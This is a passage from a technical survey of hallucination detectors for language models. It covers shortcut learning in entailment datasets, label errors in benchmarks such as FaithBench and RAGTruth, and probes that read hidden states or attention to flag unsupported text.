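|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The inspector sued the county. | The county sued the inspector. | Unsupported |
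| Changed number | An inspection found cracks in two cables. | An inspection found cracks in three cables. | Unsupported |
| Negation | The bridge remained closed throughout 2020. | The bridge did not reopen in 2020. | Supported |
| Scope | If the repairs fail, the county will demolish the bridge. | The county will demolish the bridge. | Unsupported |
| Several steps | The bridge opened in 1931, the town hall 19 years later, and the library a year after that. | The library opened in 1951. | Supported |
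| Background knowledge | The bridge opened in 1931. | The bridge opened before the Second World War. | Depends on the labelling rule |

### Shortcuts in entailment data

Some of these errors go back to the first large entailment datasets, where a model could often get the right label without comparing the two texts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI, the photo-caption dataset, correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a similar study in which such classifiers beat this baseline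 on six of ten datasets.

Crowd workers left clues to the label in the way they wrote the hypotheses. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis mentioned "at least three people", the neutral one added that she was providing for her family, and the false one said she was "not taking money". Across the dataset, words like "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction, and vague quantities were signs of entailment. The best of three entailment models that read both the caption and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

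A detector with these biases could flag "The county never reopened the bridge" as unsupported regardless of the source. MiniCheck's training data counters this by pairing the same claim with some documents that support it and others that don't.

Word overlap is a harder shortcut to remove because it usually gives the right label. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so a model that always answered "entailment" on these pairs would be right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise only, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can get those right with another shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

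To test for these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which the shortcuts would get wrong. BERT, then a leading model, got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. For example, it accepted "The judge called the lawyer" as support for "The lawyer called the judge". When the hypothesis repeated one clause of an "if" sentence, BERT was right 49% of the time for the clause inside the "if", where guessing gives 50%, and never right for the clause outside it. Adding similar examples to the training set reduced these failures, which suggests that the training data was a large part of the problem.

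### The same habits in newer detectors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested whether three MiniCheck models and two GPT models rely on word overlap with the source. They grouped the claims in LLM-AggreFact by the share of adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source. In summaries and long answers with the most overlap, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims. The detectors also wrongly flagged supported claims more often when those claims used different words from the source. The first result could have another explanation, because a single wrong word in a copied sentence is hard for anyone to spot, but reliance on overlap would produce both results.

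Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, where they added text that contained no facts. Appending "The document discusses" to an unsupported claim about water having a "structural memory" raised MiniCheck's support score from 0.005 to 0.49. They chose that example because it was striking. On average, adding such phrases to a summary raised its SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores by roughly 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors did. Scores from GPT-4o mini, used as a prompted judge, barely changed.

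MiniCheck also gave summaries lower scores after GPT-4 reworded them using negation, although the rewording was meant to preserve their content. For example, one summary said an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said the author did not realise the test wasn't on that day. GPT-4 may have accidentally changed the meaning of a few summaries, but Ramprasad and Wallace thought this was rare.

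They also trained a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap and called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. Every detector they tested did worse on the hard summaries. Bad labels may explain some of that drop, because a mislabelled summary is likely to end up in the hard group.

### Changed details and planted errors

Changing a number leaves the rest of a sentence intact, so word overlap with the source is almost no help in detecting the error. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) planted single errors in correct answers about meetings and tested a model-based checker called MARC. MARC caught 93 of 95 statements attributed to the wrong speaker, but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The length of the transcripts may make the search harder, but that applies to both kinds of error.

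Small entailment models can detect changed details well when the text is short. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave models a source sentence and two paraphrases, one of which contained an error such as a changed number, date, name or negation. On 119 English examples, an entailment model identified the incorrect paraphrase with an F1 of 0.90. Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model, averaged 0.86 over six prompts, with scores ranging from 0.69 to 0.94.

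However, choosing between two paraphrases is easier than judging one claim. If the good paraphrase scores 0.9 for support and the bad one 0.7, the model ranks them correctly, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both. An entailment model may therefore lower its score when a number is changed, but not by enough for the detector to flag the claim.

Training detectors on planted errors is one remedy, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. FactCC, an early detector, learned from summaries that its developers had altered automatically (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust the Judges?*). People wrote the errors in BUMP, a set of 889 summaries with one error each, because model-made errors differed systematically from human ones.

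Gharsallah and colleagues' own planting method produced more convincing errors. A language model made changes such as moving the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, evaluators rated the model's version and an expert's as tied in 85% of cases. But the experts were also planting errors on request, so the test can't show whether either kind resembles the errors a generator makes by itself. In RAGTruth, natural errors were more often baseless additions than conflicts with the source. A detector trained mainly on swapped dates and names would have few training examples of the more common kind.

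### Several steps and outside knowledge

*Verifying the Verifiers* separates claims that need several steps of inference from simpler ones. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, on a cleaned set of labels. HoVer requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench includes financial tables and other structured data, so its format may add to the difficulty.

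| Detector | LLM-AggreFact claims | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with nine worked examples | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| The same, with multi-step data added | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck is close to o1 on the first group and far behind on the other two. The last two rows suggest that missing training examples cause much of the gap. To make the extra 25,200 examples, a language model extracted a fact from one Wikipedia article, asked a question about it, and answered the question from another article. It repeated this to build a chain of facts, then combined them into one claim. Removing some of the supporting articles or changing a detail produced unsupported versions.

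More training can't help with outside knowledge until someone decides how much of it to allow. In one example from *Verifying the Verifiers*, a reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United to see that the source supports the claim. A model that made this connection accepted the claim, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably reject it. The same question arises when a source uses "H₂O" and a claim uses "water".

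A model with more knowledge can fill such gaps, but that knowledge can also override the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini Wikipedia articles and altered versions that stated something false. It scored an unsupported claim above a supported one 0.2% of the time with the ordinary articles and 3.1% of the time with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was true in the real world. The rate is still low, but these errors matter for fiction, disputed facts and policies that have recently changed.

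### Medical and scientific text

Specialised text makes it harder to decide which inferences are safe. In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) had language models answer biomedical questions from expert-selected evidence averaging 352 words. They split the answers into atomic facts and checked them with an entailment model and with GPT-4o mini as a prompted judge. People with medical backgrounds also scored 20 of the answers, with two people scoring each. Average correctness was 87.3% according to the human scorers, 83.0% according to the entailment model and 100% according to GPT-4o mini.

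The entailment model looks better here, but the sample has only 20 answers, and a matching average doesn't show that it flagged the right facts. Both checkers and the annotators could also consult Wikipedia when the evidence didn't support a fact. In the full test, this fallback raised the judge's score for GPT-4o mini's own answers from 25.4% to 97.3%, while the entailment model's score rose only from 77.7% to 78.2%. The judge's perfect score on the sample is therefore weak evidence of how well it checks claims against a given source.

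SciHal 2025, a competition at the SDP 2025 workshop on processing scholarly documents, tested whether detectors could label claims from an AI research assistant as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable, given the scientific abstracts behind them. A language model had altered 75% of the claims to create particular kinds of error. The winning entry, described in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), combined three small entailment models trained on the competition's data. It reached an F1, weighted by class frequency, of 0.60. Without training examples, GPT-4o reached 0.43 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.49.

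These scores are low partly because the organisers tested only claims on which an expert's first label and a language model's label had disagreed. Schopf and colleagues also found near-identical cases with different labels. When a claim added information that the abstract lacked, some annotators called it contradicted and others unverifiable. A detector with a single "unsupported" class would avoid that confusion. They also found that annotators sometimes accepted implied support and sometimes required an explicit statement, which a single class would not fix.

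### FaithBench and the hardest summaries

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten language models summarise each passage and kept the passages where five detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing noisy passages left 660 summaries of 66 passages, half of which were between 106 and 380 words long. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported spans.

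The annotators could mark a span as an ordinary hallucination, as "benign" (unsupported, but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept), or as "questionable" (people might disagree about it). The original test counted benign cases as consistent and questionable ones as hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 without either group. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Original test | Repeat, whole summaries | Repeat, summaries split into claims |
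|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.4% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 55.0% | 55.0% | 61.6% |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2% | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Removing the borderline summaries hardly changed the small detectors' results, so ambiguous labels can't be the main reason for their low scores. Splitting the summaries helped much more, probably because the detectors can miss one unsupported detail among several correct sentences.

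FaithBench is best used to compare detectors on difficult cases, because it excludes easy summaries by design. A near-chance score on it therefore doesn't mean that a detector would do as badly in ordinary use. The summaries were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher and GPT-4o. The MiniCheck models weren't used in the selection, so their scores are a somewhat fairer test, though the same summaries may also be hard for them.

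### How much of the error is in the labels

The FaithBench annotators often disagreed too. Before they discussed their labels, their chance-corrected agreement was sometimes as low as zero. After discussion, it was 0.75 for clear cases, but 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable ones.

*Verifying the Verifiers* checked for wrong labels in 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Four language models judged the claims, and people reviewed 344 cases where a model disagreed with the label and gave a plausible reason. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the claims) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). The researchers warn against applying the combined 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered the claims and balanced the labels.

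In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked the labels of 160 examples from each of four datasets in the TRUE benchmark. They found wrong labels in 6.2% of the paraphrases, 8.1% of the fact-checking claims, 16.9% of the summaries and 21.2% of the dialogue responses. In one example, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016, but "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled unsupported.

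Both studies rescored detectors on the cleaned labels. The last column below shows what share of each detector's shortfall from a perfect score disappeared.

| Detector | Measure | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Macro F1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 47% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | Macro F1 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | Accuracy | 73 | 83 | 37% |
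| Entailment model trained on the same datasets | Accuracy | 87 | 87 | 0% |

On these tests, bad labels account for up to about half of the measured error of strong general models and up to about 30% of that of entailment models. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine detectors. The entailment model in the last row had trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes along with their labeling standard.

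These shares probably favor the general models. In both studies, people reviewed only the labels that differed from the language models' answers, so they would have missed any mistake that a model and an annotator both made. A fairer check would also review a random sample of the labels that matched.

A user needs a fixed standard even if many labels are debatable. A company that checks answers about its bridges must decide whether "before the Second World War" is acceptable when the source gives only the year 1931. The usual definitions don't settle this. LLM-AggreFact requires that the context "logically" support a statement, and Godbole and Jia require that the document support all of it. Once the company has chosen a rule, a detector's verdict that breaks the rule is wrong for that company, even if other annotators would agree with it.

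Examples can convey such a rule better than a definition. When Tamber and colleagues showed o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article with the annotators' markings, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% at best without them. Part of that gain must come from hints about the article itself, since several models may make the same mistake about it. But in *Verifying the Verifiers*, nine examples unrelated to the document being checked also raised o1's macro F1 from 85.4 to 88.7.

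## How detectors read a language model's internal states

Because a language model learns to predict text, none of its hidden states or attention weights is labelled as a sign of hallucination. An internal-state detector has to learn from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers tend to occur with unsupported text.

### A linear probe from start to finish

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. Rathmayr and colleagues give a complete recipe. They apply it to an observer, but the steps are the same for a generator:

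1. Run the source, the question and the finished response through the language model once, without generating anything.
2. Choose one layer, usually near the middle, and keep only the hidden states of the response tokens. The source comes first in the input, so its hidden states are identical whether the response is faithful or not.
3. Average the hidden states of the response tokens, which gives one list of numbers per response.
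4. Standardise each number by subtracting its average over the training responses and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Fit a logistic regression on responses that people have labelled as hallucinated or supported.

For a response of $T$ tokens, with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the probability of hallucination is

$$p = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \tilde{\mathbf{h}} + b\big), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \text{standardised } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$$

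where $\sigma$ is the same function that turned logits into a support score earlier. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, a response averaged (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) after standardising, and the fitted weights were (1.1, −0.6, 0.4) with $b = -0.7$. The weighted sum is 0.88 + 0.72 + 0.20 − 0.70 = 1.10, and $\sigma(1.10)$ is about 0.75, so the probe would flag the response at a threshold of 0.5.

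A real probe has thousands of weights, enough to memorise much of its training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues fitted theirs on 15,090 responses with nothing to prevent this, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. They shrank the gap to about 0.01 by first compressing the hidden states to the 512 combinations of numbers that varied most. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. Standardising is also needed because of this penalty. A number on a large scale needs only a small weight, so the penalty would otherwise have little effect on it.

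The fitted probe works only with the model and layer it was fitted on, and it can be sensitive to small changes in how the model is run. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded the model at a different numerical precision, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

Averaging hidden states across tokens also dilutes errors, as averaging claim scores does. In a 40-token response, a wrong year may take up one or two tokens, so it directly contributes little to the average, although attention can carry some trace of the error into later tokens. Some probes use only the final token's hidden state, which can draw on everything before it. Others score each token separately.

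The best layer to read varies between models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets and found that the best layers were the 14th, 16th and 18th. Average AUROC was 0.952 with the best layer in each case, 0.941 with the middle layer and 0.918 with the last. Averaging the probabilities from five well-chosen layers gave 0.954. Using the middle layer therefore loses little, at least on data like theirs.

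### SAPLMA

Much of this work goes back to SAPLMA, a detector that Azaria and Mitchell built to test whether hidden states show that a statement is false (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, 2023). It feeds the hidden state of a sentence's last token into a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it isn't a linear probe.

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contained 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For most topics, they took a true statement from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by substituting a value from another row. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 83% at the 16th of 32 layers and 71% at the last. With an older model, OPT-6.7B, the best layer gave 71%. Showing OPT a few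 labelled examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true gave only 54%, hardly better than guessing.

The classifier did worse on sentences that OPT had written itself. On 245 of these, accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, though AUROC reached 0.76. The classifier rated about 70% of the sentences as true, when only about half were. A higher threshold, set using some of the sentences, raised accuracy to 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th. Results on statements built from tables seem to have been only a rough guide to results on sentences a model writes itself.

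### Measuring attention to the source

SAPLMA has no source document to compare a statement with, so it can only assess whether the statement is true. Attention shows more directly how a model uses a source. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's attention to the source with its attention to the text it has already written.

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. Suppose the input has $N$ tokens and the model has written $t-1$ tokens of its response. For one head, let $\alpha_i$ be the weight on token $i$ as the model produces the next token. The lookback ratio is

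$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{new}}}, \qquad A_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

Both quantities are averages per token. Here are three invented heads at the moment a model writes the year the Harwick Bridge closed, with 30 source tokens and 10 response tokens so far:

| Head | Attention to source | Attention to response | $A_{\text{source}}$ | $A_{\text{new}}$ | Lookback ratio |
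|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.75 |
| B | 75% | 25% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.13 |

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and fit a logistic regression, which gives each head a positive or negative weight and outputs the probability that the text is supported. GPT-4o provided the training labels by marking the unsupported parts of Llama's answers and news summaries, and people agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. The detector did about as well as one trained on hidden states.

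The ratio depends on the length of the response as well as on attention. If head B still gave 75% of its attention to the source after 40 response tokens, $A_{\text{new}}$ would fall to about 0.006 and the ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. A detector could therefore be learning, in part, where in a response hallucinations tend to occur.

A more basic limitation is that the ratio measures how much the model drew on the source, not whether it used the right fact. A model that attends strongly to "2019" and then writes "2016" would have a high ratio. The method therefore looks better suited to detecting baseless additions, such as the traffic figure, than conflicts with the source.

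*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's attention is from being spread evenly over the text, and feeds those values to a logistic regression. The useful signal is concentrated in the middle layers and on names and numbers. But the regression predicts whether an answer is correct, and a head can focus sharply on the wrong word.

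### Flagging words as the model writes them

An entailment model needs a complete claim, whereas a probe can read hidden states as soon as the language model processes each token, so it can flag a false name before the sentence ends. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this for people, places, dates, citations and similar details.

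The researchers had language models write long answers to prompts about science, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

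The probe is a logistic regression attached to a layer about 95% of the way through the model. It applies the formula above to each token's hidden state instead of an average, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. A marked phrase may be only partly wrong, as when only the final "02" in "born in 2002" is an error. The training loss therefore starts by treating every token in the phrase as wrong and gradually shifts to requiring a high score on at least one of them.

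A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights, to make the hidden states more useful to the probe. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times.

| Detector | AUROC, general questions | Hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | AUROC, medical questions |
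|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 |

The probes are clearly better than semantic entropy, but they would still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the LoRA version would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so only 44% of its flags would be correct. These figures are uncertain because the same web-search process labelled the training and test data. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes are probably labelling errors, and the probe may also get credit for reproducing such errors.

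A linear probe leaves the generator unchanged, but LoRA adapters can alter what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions. The penalty kept the predictions almost the same and lowered AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

A system can also act on the scores while it writes. Obeso and colleagues stopped an answer and replaced it with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Chuang and colleagues had the model generate eight continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one with the best lookback score. This raised the share of news summaries that GPT-4o rated as faithful from 49.0% to 58.6%.

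### Unsupported by the source, or unsure from memory

Obeso and colleagues' labels came from the web, so their probe learned to detect claims that are false or hard to verify. They note that it does not explicitly target text that contradicts a given source. A probe trained on RAGTruth has labels for source support. The right verdicts for these two detectors can be opposite:

| What the model writes | Detector of unsupported text should | Detector of missing knowledge should |
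|---|---|---|
| The opening date, copied from the passage, about a bridge it never met in training | pass it | flag it |
| A traffic figure that it remembers from training | flag it | pass it |
| A traffic figure that it guesses | flag it | flag it |
| The opening date, copied from the passage and also remembered | pass it | pass it |

Strong recall from memory, the internal signal in the second row, is reassuring to someone who wants to know whether a figure is true, but it is a warning sign if the response is supposed to rest on the document.

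Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states contain this recall signal and that it is a poor indicator of whether an answer is true. They gave language models 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", without a source. A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with that city. If it has learned nothing about a person, it may guess.

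To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as one of association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Probes on Llama 3 8B distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for errors of association was only 0.58 to 0.69. Some of this difference is unsurprising for the attention-based probe, because attention was used to define the groups, but that doesn't explain why a probe on the last token's hidden state showed the same pattern (0.93 against 0.69).

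Errors of association were also more common for well-known subjects, where a user may be least inclined to check the answer. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

Ideally, a detector of unsupported text would recognise whether a fact came from the source or from the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge from the source and knowledge from memory pass through largely distinct attention circuits, so their contributions may be detectable even when they don't conflict. Knowing where a fact came from still wouldn't show whether the source supports it, because a model can misread the source or remember something that the source also states.

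Some evidence suggests that one signal can indicate both whether a statement is true and whether a passage supports it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on true and false statements and found that the probes also worked on questions about a passage and on news summaries. But in those datasets, truth and support usually coincide. The correct answer to a science question is normally true with or without a passage, and Maynez and colleagues found that most of the information added in such news summaries was false. A better test would use passages that state something false, where a good support detector should accept an answer that a truth detector rejects.

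A probe may also succeed without tracking either support or knowledge. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* compares probes that receive the source with probes that receive only the answer. On one set of questions about long financial documents, the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the wrong answers on purpose, the answer-only probe nearly matched the one that also received the source. Such a probe may be responding to how wrong answers are worded. A simple check is to remove the source or swap in a different one, which should change the score if the detector measures source support.

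### Do more complex probes work better?

The linear probe has many more elaborate competitors, including neural networks and methods that track how hidden states change between layers. Lee and colleagues argue that most of this complexity is unnecessary. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ be the average hidden state of hallucinated examples and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ that of supported or factual ones. The difference between them, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$, is the mean shift. Scoring each example only by its position along this one direction gave the following results, averaged over three models and three datasets:

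| Information and classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| All directions, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| All directions, logistic regression with a penalty | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The drop to chance in the last row is expected mathematically for logistic regression. Removing the mean shift gives the two classes the same average, and the best-fitting logistic regression then gives every direction a weight of zero. The drop therefore doesn't rule out a non-linear signal in the remaining directions.

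The first row is more informative, because one direction out of about 4,000 already gets roughly three-quarters of the way from guessing to the best result. The other directions help by cancelling noise. Suppose a hidden state moves along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ when text is hallucinated, but also whenever it contains a date. If another direction responds only to dates, subtracting some of it gives a cleaner score. In the standard linear method, the weights are

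$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within each class. With thousands of numbers, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate from a few thousand examples. Using a more stable estimate raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920. Lee and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same hidden states, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in every case. That is the best evidence in the paper that a linear probe is enough.

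However, it applies to a narrow setting, in which the models only read ready-made pairs of good and bad answers. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe scored 0.943 on such pairs. But the mean shift computed from those pairs scored 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself, about the same as guessing. The mean shifts from different datasets also pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using answers from three small models. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was right, so that a probe couldn't succeed by using only features of the answer, such as its length. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on trivia questions, compared with 0.61 to 0.71 for the best linear probe. They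 had at least 643,000 training examples per model, so a poor estimate of $\Sigma$ can't explain the gap.

The design of the task may explain part of the neural network's advantage over the linear probe. If correct answers and the added word "True" are coded as +1, and wrong answers and "False" as −1, the label is the product of the two numbers, which no weighted sum can reproduce. A linear probe can succeed only to the extent that the language model has already compared the word with the answer, while a neural network can make the comparison itself. The result therefore doesn't show that a neural network would have the same advantage at ordinary hallucination detection.

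Bhandari and colleagues show that one direction isn't always enough. For one model, they compressed the hidden states to 64 directions and retrained the network. It kept 85% of its above-chance performance on the trivia questions, but only 56% on questions about more obscure subjects.

Other comparisons mostly favour simple probes. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a probe with 49,164 inputs describing how hidden states change across four layers. It scored 0.915 on HaluBench, a collection of question-answering tasks, while a single-layer version of SAPLMA scored 0.911. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They used only 500 of its responses, 400 of them for training, which may be too few for learning to detect errors as small as a single wrong word. Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probe did far better on RAGTruth with about 38 times as many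 training responses, though it read an observer model's states.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that a spurious correlation in RAGTruth accounted for much of the performance of leading internal-state detectors. After controlling for it, those detectors did no better than supervised linear probes and needed much more tuning. A more complicated probe should therefore have to beat a penalised logistic regression on a middle layer. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, LoRA improved detection by changing the hidden states, while the classifier on top stayed linear.

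## Accuracy of the two kinds of detector on the same responses

Chuang and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons of the two kinds of detector in 2024, when they introduced Lookback Lens. Llama 2 7B wrote 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases. The study compared two detectors that read internal states, Lookback Lens (which uses attention) and a probe on hidden states, with two entailment models. Both entailment models had 86 million parameters. Vectara's was trained on about 731,000 examples from other datasets, and the other was trained only on the study's own labels.

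Each detector trained on the study's labels used labels from one task and was tested on the other, so a detector tested on summaries was trained on answers. The table gives AUROC out of 100.

| Detector | Marked spans: summaries | Marked spans: answers | Eight-token windows: summaries | Eight-token windows: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's entailment model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |
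| Entailment model trained on the study's labels | 55.1 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 64.9 |
| Hidden-state probe, 28th layer | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |

In the first test, the detector distinguishes a marked phrase from a stretch of supported text. In the second, it scores every eight-token window, and a window counts as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked phrase at all. Both internal-state detectors lead by a wide margin in the first test. In the second, every detector performs poorly, and the hidden-state probe does no better than Vectara's model.

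The paper's abstract calls Lookback Lens "as effective" as a hidden-state detector or an entailment model. That fairly describes its results against the hidden-state probe but understates its lead of 4 to 23 points over Vectara's entailment model. The phrase better describes how Lookback Lens compared with Vectara's model in the guided-generation test from the previous section, where GPT-4o rated 59.0% of news summaries as faithful when Vectara's model chose the continuations and 58.6% when Lookback Lens did. The figure for the hidden-state probe was 48.9%, no better than ordinary generation.

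Those figures are for continuations of eight tokens. With four tokens, Vectara's entailment model scored 57.3% and the attention detector 53.2%. With sixteen, they scored 62.1% and 57.7%. The entailment model therefore did as well as or better than the attention detector at every length in the generation test, although it did worse in every detection test.

### Are fragments a fair input for an entailment model?

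The detection tests probably put the entailment models at a disadvantage. Suppose a summary wrongly states that the county closed the Harwick Bridge in 2016, and the marked span is "in 2016". An entailment model that receives only those words cannot determine what supposedly happened that year. An internal-state detector applied to the same two words has much more information, because the language model processed them as part of the whole sentence.

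The hallucinated and supported spans also differ in length and position, which have nothing to do with support. Hallucinated spans are the phrases GPT-4o marked, often only a name or a number. Supported spans are the text before the first marked phrase, the text after the last one, or a whole response with no marked phrases. They are therefore usually longer, and many start at the beginning of a response. Because the lookback ratio changes with position in the response, as described earlier, this difference could have helped Lookback Lens.

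The internal-state detectors' lead shrinks or disappears on eight-token windows, which are all the same length. But windows are also harder to classify because seven of the eight tokens may be fine, so the drop doesn't show how much the detectors had relied on length.

Choosing between continuations is easier for an entailment model than separating fragments by AUROC, because all eight candidates follow the same article and opening words and only have to be ranked against one another. AUROC also compares fragments from different articles, so a name from one may score lower than a supported phrase from another for reasons unrelated to hallucination. Neither test closely matches the task of a user who wants to check finished sentences.

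### Four probes, a span detector and MiniCheck on RAGTruth

Rathmayr and colleagues compared detectors on the 2,700 whole responses in RAGTruth's test split, of which 34.9% contain a hallucination. Their Grounding Probe, described in the previous section, is a linear probe on an observer. They fitted it separately for four observers, three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

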